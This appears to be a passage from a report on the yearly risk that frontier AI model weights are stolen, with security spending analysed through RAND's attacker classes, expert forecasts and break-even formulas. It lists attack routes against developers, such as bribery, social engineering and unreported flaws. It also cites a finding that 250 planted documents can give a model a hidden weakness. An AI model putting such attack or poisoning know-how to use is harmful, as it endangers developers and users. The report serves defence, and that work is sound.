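Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, and weight theft is much rarer than the two intrusions a day he assumed. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of weight theft a year and checks 1,000 large file transfers a day with an equally accurate alarm. The developer would get between three and four false alarms a year and one true alarm about every 70 years, so about one alarm in 260 would be true.

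Axelsson worried that staff would learn to ignore an alarm that was wrong half the time. His evidence came from power stations and factories, because nobody had tested this in computer security. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. With only four alarms a year, though, a developer could investigate every one. Ignoring alarms that are probably false makes sense only if there are too many to check or the loss from a missed attack would be small.

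Anyone estimating a rate from alarm counts has to correct for both kinds of error:

true rate = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In Axelsson's example, the count of 24 flagged records a day is close to the true figure of 20 only because the six missed records partly offset the ten false alarms. At one false alarm per thousand records, the raw count would be more than 1,000 a day, about 50 times the true figure.

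### When the calculation itself may be wrong

An analyst can also get a very low figure by studying a developer's defences instead of its record. If one serious thief a year has to get past six safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, multiplying the six failure rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of theft a year.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the chance of theft if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may not be. The full chance has two parts:

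P(theft) = P(theft if sound) × P(sound) + P(theft if flawed) × P(flawed)

In this case, a single administrator's account might be able to switch off all six safeguards. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw like this exists, and that the yearly risk would be 2% if it did. The second part of the formula is then 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 5,000. This is 200 times the original estimate, so the first part hardly affects the total.

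| Chance that the argument is flawed | Yearly chance of theft if it is | Overall yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 0.12% | About 1 in 77,000 |
| 1% | 2% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 2% | About 1 in 500 |

Even in the top row, where the analyst is almost certain of the argument, the overall chance is twice the claimed one.

Serious errors are common enough to justify this caution. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had left out an important reaction. A security argument is probably more fragile than one in physics, since thieves look for its mistakes.

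Allowing for error tends to raise a very low risk estimate, because an estimate of one in a million can fall only slightly but could rise a great deal. Errors in a moderate estimate can more easily cancel out. For example, if an analyst puts the risk at 2.5% and there is a 10% chance that it is really 5%, the average rises only to 2.75%, and a possible error in the other direction could offset that increase.

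Another objection is that this reasoning would make it impossible to call anything safe. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments reduce the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the overall chance in the example falls to about one in 330,000. Two arguments that both assume honest administrators are not independent, because one dishonest administrator could invalidate both.

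The developers' record is too short to confirm the claim. By the rule of three, setting an upper limit of one in a million on the yearly risk would take three million organisation-years without a recorded event, or 600,000 years for five developers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the claim is flawed and the yearly risk is really 2%. The 20 organisation-years without a recorded event would lower that chance only to about 0.7%, because a clean record is likely even at a 2% risk.

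A developer can test parts of the argument much sooner by checking its predictions about smaller, more common failures, as Ord and colleagues recommend. If two of the safeguards each fail in 10% of tests and are independent, both should fail in about one of every 100 tests. If both fail in eight of every 100, they share a weakness, and multiplying their failure rates was a mistake.

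## Expert judgements and forecasts of weight theft

Past thefts and security tests leave the yearly risk to a frontier developer very uncertain, so analysts also ask people who have carried out or defended against attacks, some of whom know about thefts that never became public. Their published judgements include scores for individual attack methods, a scenario that gives a date for a Chinese theft, and the price on a prediction market, but hardly any include a yearly probability.

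### How RAND scored 38 attack vectors

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimates how likely different attackers are to succeed with different methods. RAND interviewed 32 experts, although the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously. Six worked in national security for a government, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

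The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, most of which had a documented real-world example. The list also includes some that most of the experts who commented on them thought were likely to emerge, and a few that several experts knew from undisclosed cases.

RAND then divided attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC).

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Examples |
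|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, for a year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by intelligence agencies |
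| OC5 | 1,000 people, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Experts gave each class a score from 1 to 5 on each vector. RAND showed them tentative results, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages. People who see a number before giving their own tend to stay close to it, so the experts may have agreed less than the final scores suggest.

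RAND also discarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that criminals can't carry out an attack that some had already carried out. This is sensible, but it probably pushes scores up, because it is much easier to find a case that disproves a claim that an attack is impossible than one that disproves a claim that it is easy.

Each score stands for a range of probabilities. The table gives the ranges for five of the vectors.

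| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick an employee (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Find and exploit a flaw that nobody has reported | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribe an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Reach a network cut off from the internet | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
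| Work out the weights from the model's answers | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

OC5 operations get the top score on 20 of the 38 attack vectors, OC4 operations on nine, OC3 operations on two, and amateurs and lone professionals on none.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 attackers than about states, so the scores are least certain for states, the attackers most likely to want a frontier model. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on bribery, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers.

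### A chance per attempt

Each percentage is the chance that one attempt succeeds against an average technology company with only basic defences, not a yearly frequency. Each covers only one step towards the weights.

RAND did not estimate the chance of completing a whole theft. Combining its scores into an overall chance would require knowing which vectors an attacker must use together and which are alternatives. If a theft requires four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the attacker completes all of them 41% of the time. An attacker who tries five independent routes, each with a 20% chance, succeeds on at least one 67% of the time. Real operations combine required steps with alternative routes.

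The lowest score is also too broad for estimating rare events. It covers chances from zero to 20%, and RAND treats an attack with this score as probably infeasible for that class of attacker. Yet if ten attackers each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. The full range of yearly rates taken from other industries, 0.1% to 8%, would also fall within this score.

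To convert the chance of theft per attempt into a yearly rate, an analyst needs the number of attempts. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Suppose that one country runs 100 operations a year, aims one of them at one of five frontier developers, and has a 10% chance of copying the weights out (the targeting rate and the chance of success are invented). The risk to each developer is then 2% a year. If the country targets one of them only once every ten years, the risk is 0.2% a year. An analyst can't determine from RAND's scores which figure is closer to the truth.

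RAND thinks its scores may be too low, partly because states probably have methods that the experts had never heard of. It also warns against judging an attack by its price. An unreported flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, for example, but a state that already has one can use it against another target for much less.

### Five security levels

RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describe defences that should stop the attacker class of the same number. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied everywhere. SL3 adds protection against insiders, mainly by limiting who can read the weights and requiring those people to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. SL4 relies on hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except when the model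 is in production. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve as of 2024. The experts disagreed about how much protection the higher levels would provide. Some thought SL3 defences would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The definitions don't give a probability either, because they describe a system at SL3 as one that "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers without quantifying "likely". *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, requires a 95% chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. Even at that standard, a developer that faced five independent attempts in a year would have about a 23% chance of losing its weights that year.

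Outsiders can only estimate which level a company has reached, because companies keep most details of their defences secret. Dean guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights in December 2024 and that Google might be at level 3. He gave the lower rating mainly because around 1,000 employees at a leading company could work with the weights, which made insiders hard to stop. He expected the leading US company to reach level 3 by December 2026.

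Anthropic announced stronger protections for its weights in May 2025. They were designed to stop criminal groups and less sophisticated insiders, but not states that target Anthropic specifically or insiders with extensive access. This suggests that Anthropic was then aiming for somewhere between SL2 and SL3. A company's aim is weaker evidence than a test, but neither Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic nor Hacktron's at OpenAI tested the protection of the weights.

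### Know-how is easier to steal

A RAND study published in July 2026 lists 44 attack vectors for stealing algorithmic insights, the know-how behind good models. A thief may need only a short conversation, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen, so limits on outgoing data protect this know-how much less than they protect weights.

The two studies differ most in their assessments of weak attackers. The first gives amateurs at most a 20% chance of getting weights through bribery. In the second, RAND reports that participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. These threats can include employees unintentionally giving away an idea at a conference or over dinner.

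Dean similarly compares thefts of secrets and weights. He counts a theft of secrets as serious if one of a company's ten most important kilobytes leaks in a month. For weights, his figure is about two terabytes, which is about two billion times as much data, although he puts the difference at a million times. He thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal the secrets.

To estimate how many insiders are already leaking, Dean used a base rate from the Manhattan Project. He assumed that 0.5% of the people with access to a leading US company's main secrets were spying or passing on information under pressure, or five people out of 1,000 in December 2024. The base rate comes from a single project and counts only the spies who were eventually identified. However, a small poll in January 2025 gave a similar figure. Participants estimated a 51% chance that a US government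 project with 200 top AI researchers would have at least one foreign spy or coerced person, which is about 0.36% per researcher if the risks are independent.

RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Know-how can therefore be very valuable, and a government might decide that it can get most of what it wants by stealing a few ideas. There would then be fewer attempts to steal weights, but AI companies would be no safer from espionage.

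RAND thinks the measures at its two lowest levels for protecting insights are close to ordinary good practice, and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. This is a cautious guess about the industry as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular company has reached even those levels.

### AI 2027's date for a Chinese theft

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario about how AI might develop over the following years. In it, China falls behind a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and steals the weights of the company's best model. Dean's supplement puts the theft in early 2027. It predicts that the US government will find out within a month and that OpenBrain will respond by strengthening its security to level 4.

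*AI 2027* sets the theft in early 2027, but this is not a forecast that a theft will probably happen then. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says the team wanted it to be detailed and as plausible as possible, even if a particular hypothesis was unlikely. The overall timeline was close to the lead author's median when the team began writing. The theft also depends on earlier events, such as AI agents taking over much of OpenBrain's coding. If AI progressed more slowly than that, China would have less reason to steal the model in early 2027.

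The best evidence of what security specialists expected comes from a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78% is not the probability of a theft, because someone who put the chance at 51% and someone who put it at 99% would both have agreed.

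The answers still imply a rough annual rate. If "most likely" means just over 50% within five years, and the risk is the same for each of five developers, each has a little under a 3% chance of theft a year. If it means 80%, the chance is about 6%. Both figures are in the upper part of the range taken from other industries. But the question doesn't specify how to decide the outcome, so if a theft stayed secret, the majority would be right but no one could show it.

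Dean sometimes departed from his polls. The ten participants in the January 2025 poll gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of a theft in 2027 within a month. Dean raised this a little and wrote the discovery into the story, arguing that officials would be paying closer attention by then. He may be right, but the story therefore differs from what the participants thought most likely.

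Only part of the forecast can be tested by early December 2026. Dean expected the length of hacking task that AI could complete half the time to grow sixfold during 2026, from 50 minutes to five hours. AISI's tests show almost the same yearly growth, although AISI defined success differently and timed one expert instead of a team of five. This supports Dean's view of how quickly AI is getting better at hacking, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China will try to steal a model.

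### A market on a public announcement

*Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of …* is a prediction market about stolen weights on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Traders who think a price is too low or too high can profit by moving it. In May 2026, the price of "yes" was 41%.

The market resolves to "yes" if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes somebody stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The attack must have happened after the market opened. Thefts from xAI or Chinese developers don't count, nor do thefts that only a government or newspaper reports. The stolen model can be old or minor, so the market covers more than thefts of leading models.

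The price should therefore combine several chances:

chance of "yes" = chance of a theft × chance that the company notices × chance that it announces the theft in time

A market price of 5% could mean a 5% chance of a theft that the company is certain to announce, or a 50% chance of a theft that it has a 10% chance of announcing. An analyst can't work out the risk of theft from the price without knowing how likely a theft is to be detected and disclosed. The same is true of the record of past thefts.

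The formula also gives a reason to doubt the 41%. If only a quarter of thefts become public in time, a theft that was certain to happen would justify a price of only 25%. A price of 41% would require about two thefts from the four companies in the remaining seven months. The Jeffreys prior, updated on 20 organisation-years without a public theft, gives about a 5% chance of a public theft at the four companies in that time (2.3 organisation-years). The market's broader terms would raise that estimate somewhat, but probably not to 41%.

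Thin trading is a likely explanation for the gap. The market had only 36 traders, and one bet of 78 units of play money lowered the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. Manifold offers new users 1,000 units, so a single person with an unusual opinion could have moved the price a long way.

At least two of the traders were AI programs, and both bet on "no". One estimated the chance at 18% when the price was above 40%. It noted that Anthropic had disclosed unauthorised access to an unreleased model in April 2026 but said nobody had stolen the weights. The other estimated 25% when the price was about 54%. Neither bet enough to bring the price down to its estimate.

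By early December 2026, none of the known breaches at the four companies, including Cathedral's at Anthropic, had met the market's terms. If the market resolves "no", that will be weak evidence that 41% was too high. A forecast of 5% implies a 95% chance of a "no", while the market's 41% implies a 59% chance, so a "no" would favour the lower forecast by about 1.6 to 1.

### Shared sources and slow feedback

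The forecasts also rely partly on each other, so the RAND study, Dean's scenario and the market are not three independent opinions. Dean took his security levels and attacker classes from RAND, and one of the trading programs cited Dean's date of early 2027 as a reason to expect no theft in 2026.

Opinions within a poll can overlap in the same way. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *c*, averaging their answers reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent people:

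*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

If the judgements of 27 people had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), they would provide about as much information as two independent judgements. A high correlation is plausible because people who attend the same AI security workshops read the same reports and know each other. The participants also chose to spend a day on AI security, so they were probably more worried about theft than the average security specialist.

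Some experts also have a financial interest in how serious the threat appears. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study. Irregular tests AI models for security risks. Security staff at AI companies may want larger budgets, though their employers have reason to tell customers and investors that their models are safe. These interests could push estimates up or down. They don't make the experts wrong, but they are a reason to look for the evidence behind an estimate.

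Slow feedback is a bigger problem, because experts on weight theft almost never find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts of a 30% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 30% of those days. If one expert puts the risk of theft at 1% a year for each developer and another puts it at 5%, five developers would have to go nearly 15 years without a theft (73 developer-years) for the evidence to favour the first expert by 20 to 1, even assuming that every theft becomes known.

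Forecasters' good track records on other rare events only partly indicate how accurate their forecasts of weight theft will be. Racetrack bettors tend to overvalue horses that are unlikely to win, even though they get quick and clear results. Traders on a small play-money market could easily make the same mistake about an alarming but unlikely event.

Experts are still worth asking. The national security officials whom RAND interviewed know about state operations that aren't in any public database. Experts can also account for changes that make old data misleading, such as AI models that find software flaws in hours. RAND's experts also came to share a concern about insiders, a risk that counts of outside attacks wouldn't include.

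Experts are probably most useful when they estimate the parts of a calculation that they have seen firsthand. A company's security chief may know how many serious intrusions the company detected last year. A former intelligence official who knows of 40 thefts of guarded technology, two of which became public, could estimate that about 5% of such thefts are disclosed, without naming any victims. That estimate would be more informative than the official's guess about the yearly chance of weight theft, because the share of thefts that become public is one of the main things we can't learn from the public record.

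## Choosing defences under uncertain probabilities

A developer has to set its security budget when nobody knows whether the yearly risk of having a leading model's weights stolen is closer to 0.1% or 8%. If a defence is worth buying at both figures, or at neither, the developer doesn't need to know which is closer. Otherwise, it can work out how likely a theft would have to be for the defence to be worth its cost.

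### Common losses or irreversible ones

Some people would spend first on the attacks that already cost companies money, such as stolen keys and hijacked processors. Their best argument is that the company can see whether the spending works. If a new way of managing keys stops LLMjacking, the surprise bills shrink within months. A company can't check this way whether guarding its weight server better prevented a theft, because in most years there would have been no theft anyway. Defences against common attacks can also stop rare ones, because both use many of the same openings. For example, an ordinary criminal might well have tried the old test account that Russian intelligence used to get into Microsoft.

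A common mistake is to assume that a loss that hasn't happened yet won't happen. A company that bases its security budget on last year's losses will spend nothing on preventing weight theft until someone steals its weights, and it can't recover the stolen copy afterwards.

Others would spend first on preventing the single losses that would be largest and impossible to undo. A theft that cost $5 billion would do as much damage as 50,000 LLMjacking bills of $100,000, so even a small chance of it can outweigh the common losses. A company can improve its defences after a key is stolen, but the first theft of a model may already do the most serious harm. Some of the strongest protections also take years to build, so a developer that starts only after a theft will stay exposed long afterwards.

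People on this side tend to choose defences by the size of the imagined loss alone. If someone puts the loss at $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million yearly chance justifies spending up to $1 million a year to remove it. The same reasoning justifies spending as much on every other imaginable disaster with the same odds and loss. They can also easily buy impressive hardware while neglecting routine repairs, but a sealed server is little use if a stolen administrator's password opens it.

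The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both should want a cheap defence that stops common attacks and also hinders rare ones. Their dispute is about expensive defences that help only against a rare theft, whose value depends on how likely that theft is.

### The break-even probability

If a loss has a yearly probability *p*, it costs the company *p* × loss a year on average. A defence that removes part of the risk saves that share of the average cost. The defence breaks even when its saving equals its price:

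*p* × loss × share of risk removed = cost

*p* = cost ÷ (loss × share of risk removed)

This value of *p* is the break-even probability. If the true probability is higher, the defence saves more than it costs on average.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a frontier developer is considering spending $20 million a year on a programme to protect its weights. A theft would cost $5 billion, and the programme would remove 30% of the risk. The break-even probability is $20 million ÷ ($5 billion × 0.3), or about 1.3% a year. A smaller company is considering spending $20,000 a year on better key management, which would remove 80% of the risk of a $100,000 bill. Its break-even probability is $20,000 ÷ ($100,000 × 0.8), or 25% a year. The programme against the rare theft costs a thousand times as much but pays for itself at a far lower probability.

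These answers are only as good as the two guesses behind them. The table varies both for the $20 million programme.

| Loss from a theft | Programme removes 10% of the risk | Removes 30% | Removes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 40% | 13% | 6.7% |
| $5 billion | 4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| $50 billion | 0.4% | 0.13% | 0.07% |

The rates borrowed from other industries ran from about 0.1% to 8% a year. If a theft would cost $500 million and the programme removes at most 30% of the risk, the break-even probability is above that range, so the developer should look for a cheaper defence. If a theft would cost $50 billion and the programme removes 60% of the risk, the break-even probability is below the range and the programme is worth buying. In either case, a better estimate of the probability wouldn't change the decision unless it fell outside the range.

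The original case falls in the middle, where the probability matters, but the developer doesn't have to decide which end of the range is right, because average savings depend only on the average probability. Suppose it thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 8%. The average reaches 1.3% once it gives the higher figure about a 16% chance. A developer that is five-sixths sure it faces only an ordinary company's risk should therefore still buy the programme.

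The key-management measure has no such range, because nobody has a reliable rate of LLMjacking per company. The illustrative rates for the October wave of platform breaches, 7 and 84 per 100 organisation-years, fall on either side of 25%. A customer's risk is lower than its platform's, since thieves don't use every key they steal.

Knowing the size of the loss helps more here. For a company that could lose $1 million, as some of Mandiant's clients did, the break-even probability falls to 2.5%. For a programmer who would lose $1,000, the $20,000 measure would break even only at 25 thefts a year. A spending limit on the key would be a better choice for that programmer because it costs almost nothing.

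The order of purchase also affects the calculation. If a second $20 million programme would remove 30% of the risk left by the first, it removes only 21% of the original risk, and its break-even probability rises from 1.3% to 1.9%. Ten defences may therefore not all be worth buying together, even if each looks worthwhile alone.

The share of risk a defence removes is often as hard to estimate as the probability of an attack. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) built a program to spot abusive users of an AI service and tested it on synthetic data with known abusers. The program scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true answers, but only 0.313 against the incomplete and partly wrong labels that a real company's safety team would have had. A company relying on those labels could easily have rejected a detector that worked almost perfectly. The result may not carry over to real traffic, but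 the problem is general, because a company that misses attacks can't tell how many its defences stop.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit

The break-even formula tests whether one defence is worth a given price. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb looked at total security spending and found that, under certain assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects.

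One version of their model shows where the number comes from. Let *v* be the yearly chance of a loss *L* if the company spends nothing extra, so that its expected loss is *vL*. Suppose that spending *z* reduces the chance to *v*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective each dollar is. Each dollar then removes the same share of the remaining risk, so later dollars save less than earlier ones. The company's net gain is

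*vL*(1 − e^(−*kz*)) − *z*

It should keep spending until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar, which happens when *kvL*e^(−*kz*) = 1. Solving for *z* gives

*z* = ln(*kvL*) ÷ *k*

The best spending is a share ln(*x*) ÷ *x* of the expected loss, where *x* = *kvL*. This share reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, when *x* = e.

With a 2% yearly chance of losing $5 billion, the expected loss is $100 million and the limit is about 37% of that, or $37 million a year. This is a ceiling, though people sometimes quote it as a target. If *x* is 1 or less, for example, the company should spend nothing, because even the first dollar saves less than a dollar.

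The ceiling depends on how the risk falls as spending rises. In 2006 the computer scientist Jan Willemson showed that if the risk falls in other plausible ways, the best amount to spend could be half of the expected loss or more. Protecting model weights may well be such a case. If a company isolates nine of the ten servers that hold its weights, a thief can still use the tenth, so most of the benefit may come from the last 10% of the spending.

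The more serious problem is that *L* includes only the company's own loss. If a thief used a stolen model to attack hospitals or help design a weapon, other people would bear most of the loss. Suppose the theft would cost outsiders $20 billion on top of the developer's $5 billion. At a 2% yearly chance, the total expected loss is $500 million and the ceiling is about $184 million, which is more than the developer's own expected loss of $100 million.

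Counting the harm to outsiders also cuts the break-even probability for the $20 million programme from 1.3% to about 0.27%. If the true risk is 0.5% a year, the programme reduces the developer's expected losses by $7.5 million and everyone's combined expected losses by $37.5 million. It is therefore worth its cost to society as a whole, but not to a developer that counts only its own losses.

That gap is the main economic argument for regulation or public money. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these systems believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection, so they used penalties and rewards to change companies' incentives.

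### Which defences stop the most kinds of attack

When the probabilities are this uncertain, a defence that works against many attacks is a safer choice than one that works against a single attack, because it helps if any of several estimates turns out to be too low. The table ranks eight defences by how many of seven attack types they reduce: LLMjacking, hijacked processors, ransomware, sabotage of training, theft of other data, and weight theft by outsiders or by insiders. The entries are judgements based on how the known attacks worked, and a defence counts even if it only slows the attacker down. The last column marks defences that a developer must start work on before there is good evidence they are needed.

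| Defence | Attacks it reduces | Number | Time needed | Start before the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys with narrow permissions | All except weight theft by insiders | 6 | Weeks to months | No |
| Limits on suppliers' access | LLMjacking, ransomware, sabotage, data theft, weight theft by outsiders | 5 | Months | No |
| Cluster controls closed to the internet | Hijacked processors, ransomware, sabotage, data theft, weight theft by outsiders | 5 | Days to weeks | No |
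| Insider controls | Sabotage, data theft, weight theft by insiders | 3 | About a year | No |
| Limits on outgoing data | Bulk data theft, weight theft by outsiders and insiders | 3 | About a year in software, perhaps five for physical limits | Yes, for physical limits |
| Fewer copies of the weights | Weight theft by outsiders and insiders | 2 | About a year | No |
| Confidential computing | Data theft, weight theft by outsiders | 2 | A year or more | Yes |
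| Dedicated hardware for weights | Weight theft by outsiders and insiders | 2 | Perhaps five years | Yes |

Short-lived keys come first because so many attacks begin with a stolen key. In both cases that Wiz traced, keys that expired after a day would have stopped working before heavy use began. Expiry alone won't stop a faster thief. Lee cites decoys run by the firm Pillar Security, where attackers first used an exposed key after nine minutes. The thief supplying Jet Night ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours, so a key that lasts a day also needs a spending limit.

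Limits on suppliers' access matter because a company can lose data from systems it doesn't run. Before giving a supplier a key, a company can ask what a thief could read with it. Cursor's key at Fireworks was read-only, but it still exposed passwords. Of the eight defences, closing cluster controls to outsiders probably gives the most protection for the effort. The owners of the exposed Ray servers could have kept most attackers out with a firewall.

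The defences lower in the table do more against weight theft. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to let fewer people read them. In Nevo's example, cutting access from 50 people to 10 would raise the chance that nobody leaks the weights from a little over a third to 82%. But a company with only one copy is easier to hold to ransom, so it still needs a well-guarded backup.

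Confidential computing runs a program in an isolated part of the processor that the machine's owner can't read, which suits developers that rent other companies' chips. According to *CloakLM*, current systems encrypt the weights on their way to the chip and control which programs can read them there, but the weights are unencrypted in the chip's memory, so someone with physical access to the hardware might still recover them. The protection also fails if any machine involved lacks it.

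*CloakLM* puts the delay added by confidential computing at about 10% to 20%, and cites this as the reason most inference runs without it. The paper proposes a different method, which gives some reason to stress the drawbacks of this one. If the delay forced a developer to spend an extra $100 million a year on chips (an invented figure), and confidential computing removed 30% of the risk of a $5 billion loss, the break-even probability would be 6.7% a year. Slower service is sometimes the main cost of a defence, and it may not appear in the security budget.

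The eight defences do little against distillation or floods of junk requests, because both attacks use the service's public interface. For these attacks, Lee's chart of defences lists rate limits and monitoring of users' behaviour. None of the eight would catch poisoned training data either. Lee cites a joint study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that as few as 250 planted documents could give a model of any size a hidden weakness. His chart shows no remedy short of retraining once the model is in service, so developers have to screen the data before training.

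Ranking defences by how many attack types they address favours starting with common losses. It gives LLMjacking the same weight as the theft of a frontier model, and the only defences likely to hinder a determined state rank near the bottom. A developer with a valuable model should use the ranking to decide which defences to buy first and the break-even probability to decide when to stop buying more.

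### Defences that take years

RAND thought in 2024 that the defences needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and install. These defences include isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, and hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers.

Waiting for proof of the threat is a poor strategy for such measures. If the risk of theft is 2% a year and a developer starts work only after a rival's model is stolen, it has about a 10% chance of losing its own model during the five years it takes to build the defences. The theft from the rival would also suggest that the 2% estimate was too low.

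Starting early costs more than it seems to, though. Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year for ten years, but the defence works only for the last five. The break-even probability then doubles to 2.7%. The hardware may also be out of date by the time it is ready.

A cheaper approach is to do only the slowest work in advance. A developer could pay for a design, test a small version and choose data centres with room for an isolated network, then build the rest when the evidence or the model's abilities justify it. If this cut the remaining work from five years to two, the chance of a theft before the work was finished would fall from about 10% to 4%.

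The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, can help companies decide when to start building defences. Companies that sign the code sort models into tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. If a company expects to reach the next tier in two years but needs five to build the matching defences, it is already late. The code doesn't settle the dispute about where to spend first, because its introduction calls both for measures in proportion to the risk and for precaution where the data are too poor to assess it.

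### What experts and companies put first

RAND's 2024 study listed eight urgent priorities for frontier developers. They include fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, an insider-threat programme, stronger interfaces between users and models, several layers of defence, outside testers who imitate real attackers, and confidential computing. RAND thought most of these were feasible within about a year, and no frontier developer had fully adopted them all. The study covers only weights, so its list focuses on preventing the largest loss. It doesn't feature short-lived keys or supplier contracts, which would rank near the top if the aim were to reduce the kind of costs incurred last year.

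*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, comes closer to testing the two approaches against each other. Fourteen specialists at a workshop scored possible projects for importance, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. The organisers then calculated each project's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort it would need and how much work others were already doing on it.

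Sharing information about incidents and managing the risks of AI agents were the only two projects ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective. The project ranked most important was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, while a website of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

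This fits the idea that the best protections against the worst losses are expensive and slow. But the specialists compared projects with each other, not with the size of a loss, so the results don't show that those protections aren't worth buying. "Cost" here includes effort and coordination as well as money. The paper discloses a conflict of interest. Staff of Irregular, which sells security testing, helped design the interviews and the workshop, and standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Independent reviewers who knew about the conflict checked for bias.

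Developers' published commitments show which attackers a company means to stop, but rarely what it spends or how well its defences work. Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, for example, excluded states that target the company specifically. Companies that sign the EU code must state a "Security Goal" naming the attackers they defend against, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. This makes gaps easier to see. If a company's goal covers only criminals, it has in effect decided that defending against states isn't worth the cost.

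A sample framework on METR's website, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), includes encrypted weights, limits on unmonitored access by staff and measures against insiders. It exempts models that are weaker than one anyone can already download. The break-even formula supports this exemption, because a thief gains little from stealing such a model, so the loss is small.

These promises are no longer purely voluntary. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow their own rules (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require much the same, with penalties of up to $1 million the first time a developer breaks its own framework and up to $3 million after that. A developer that promised the $20 million programme and then skipped it would save money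 even after paying the fine, though it might lose customers after a public lawsuit.

Neither state tells a developer how strong its defences must be. Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to go further or to hold back:

| Approach | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High, including defence against states | High |
| Government buys only from approved developers | Medium | Medium |
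| Industry certifies its own members | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low |

The researchers judged the ratings from their case studies and interviews. They don't recommend one approach for everyone, because the choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI will be and whether companies have enough reason to protect it themselves. Someone who thinks a theft would mostly hurt its owner can reasonably choose a lower row, while someone who expects large harm to outsiders should prefer the first row.

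### What companies have to report

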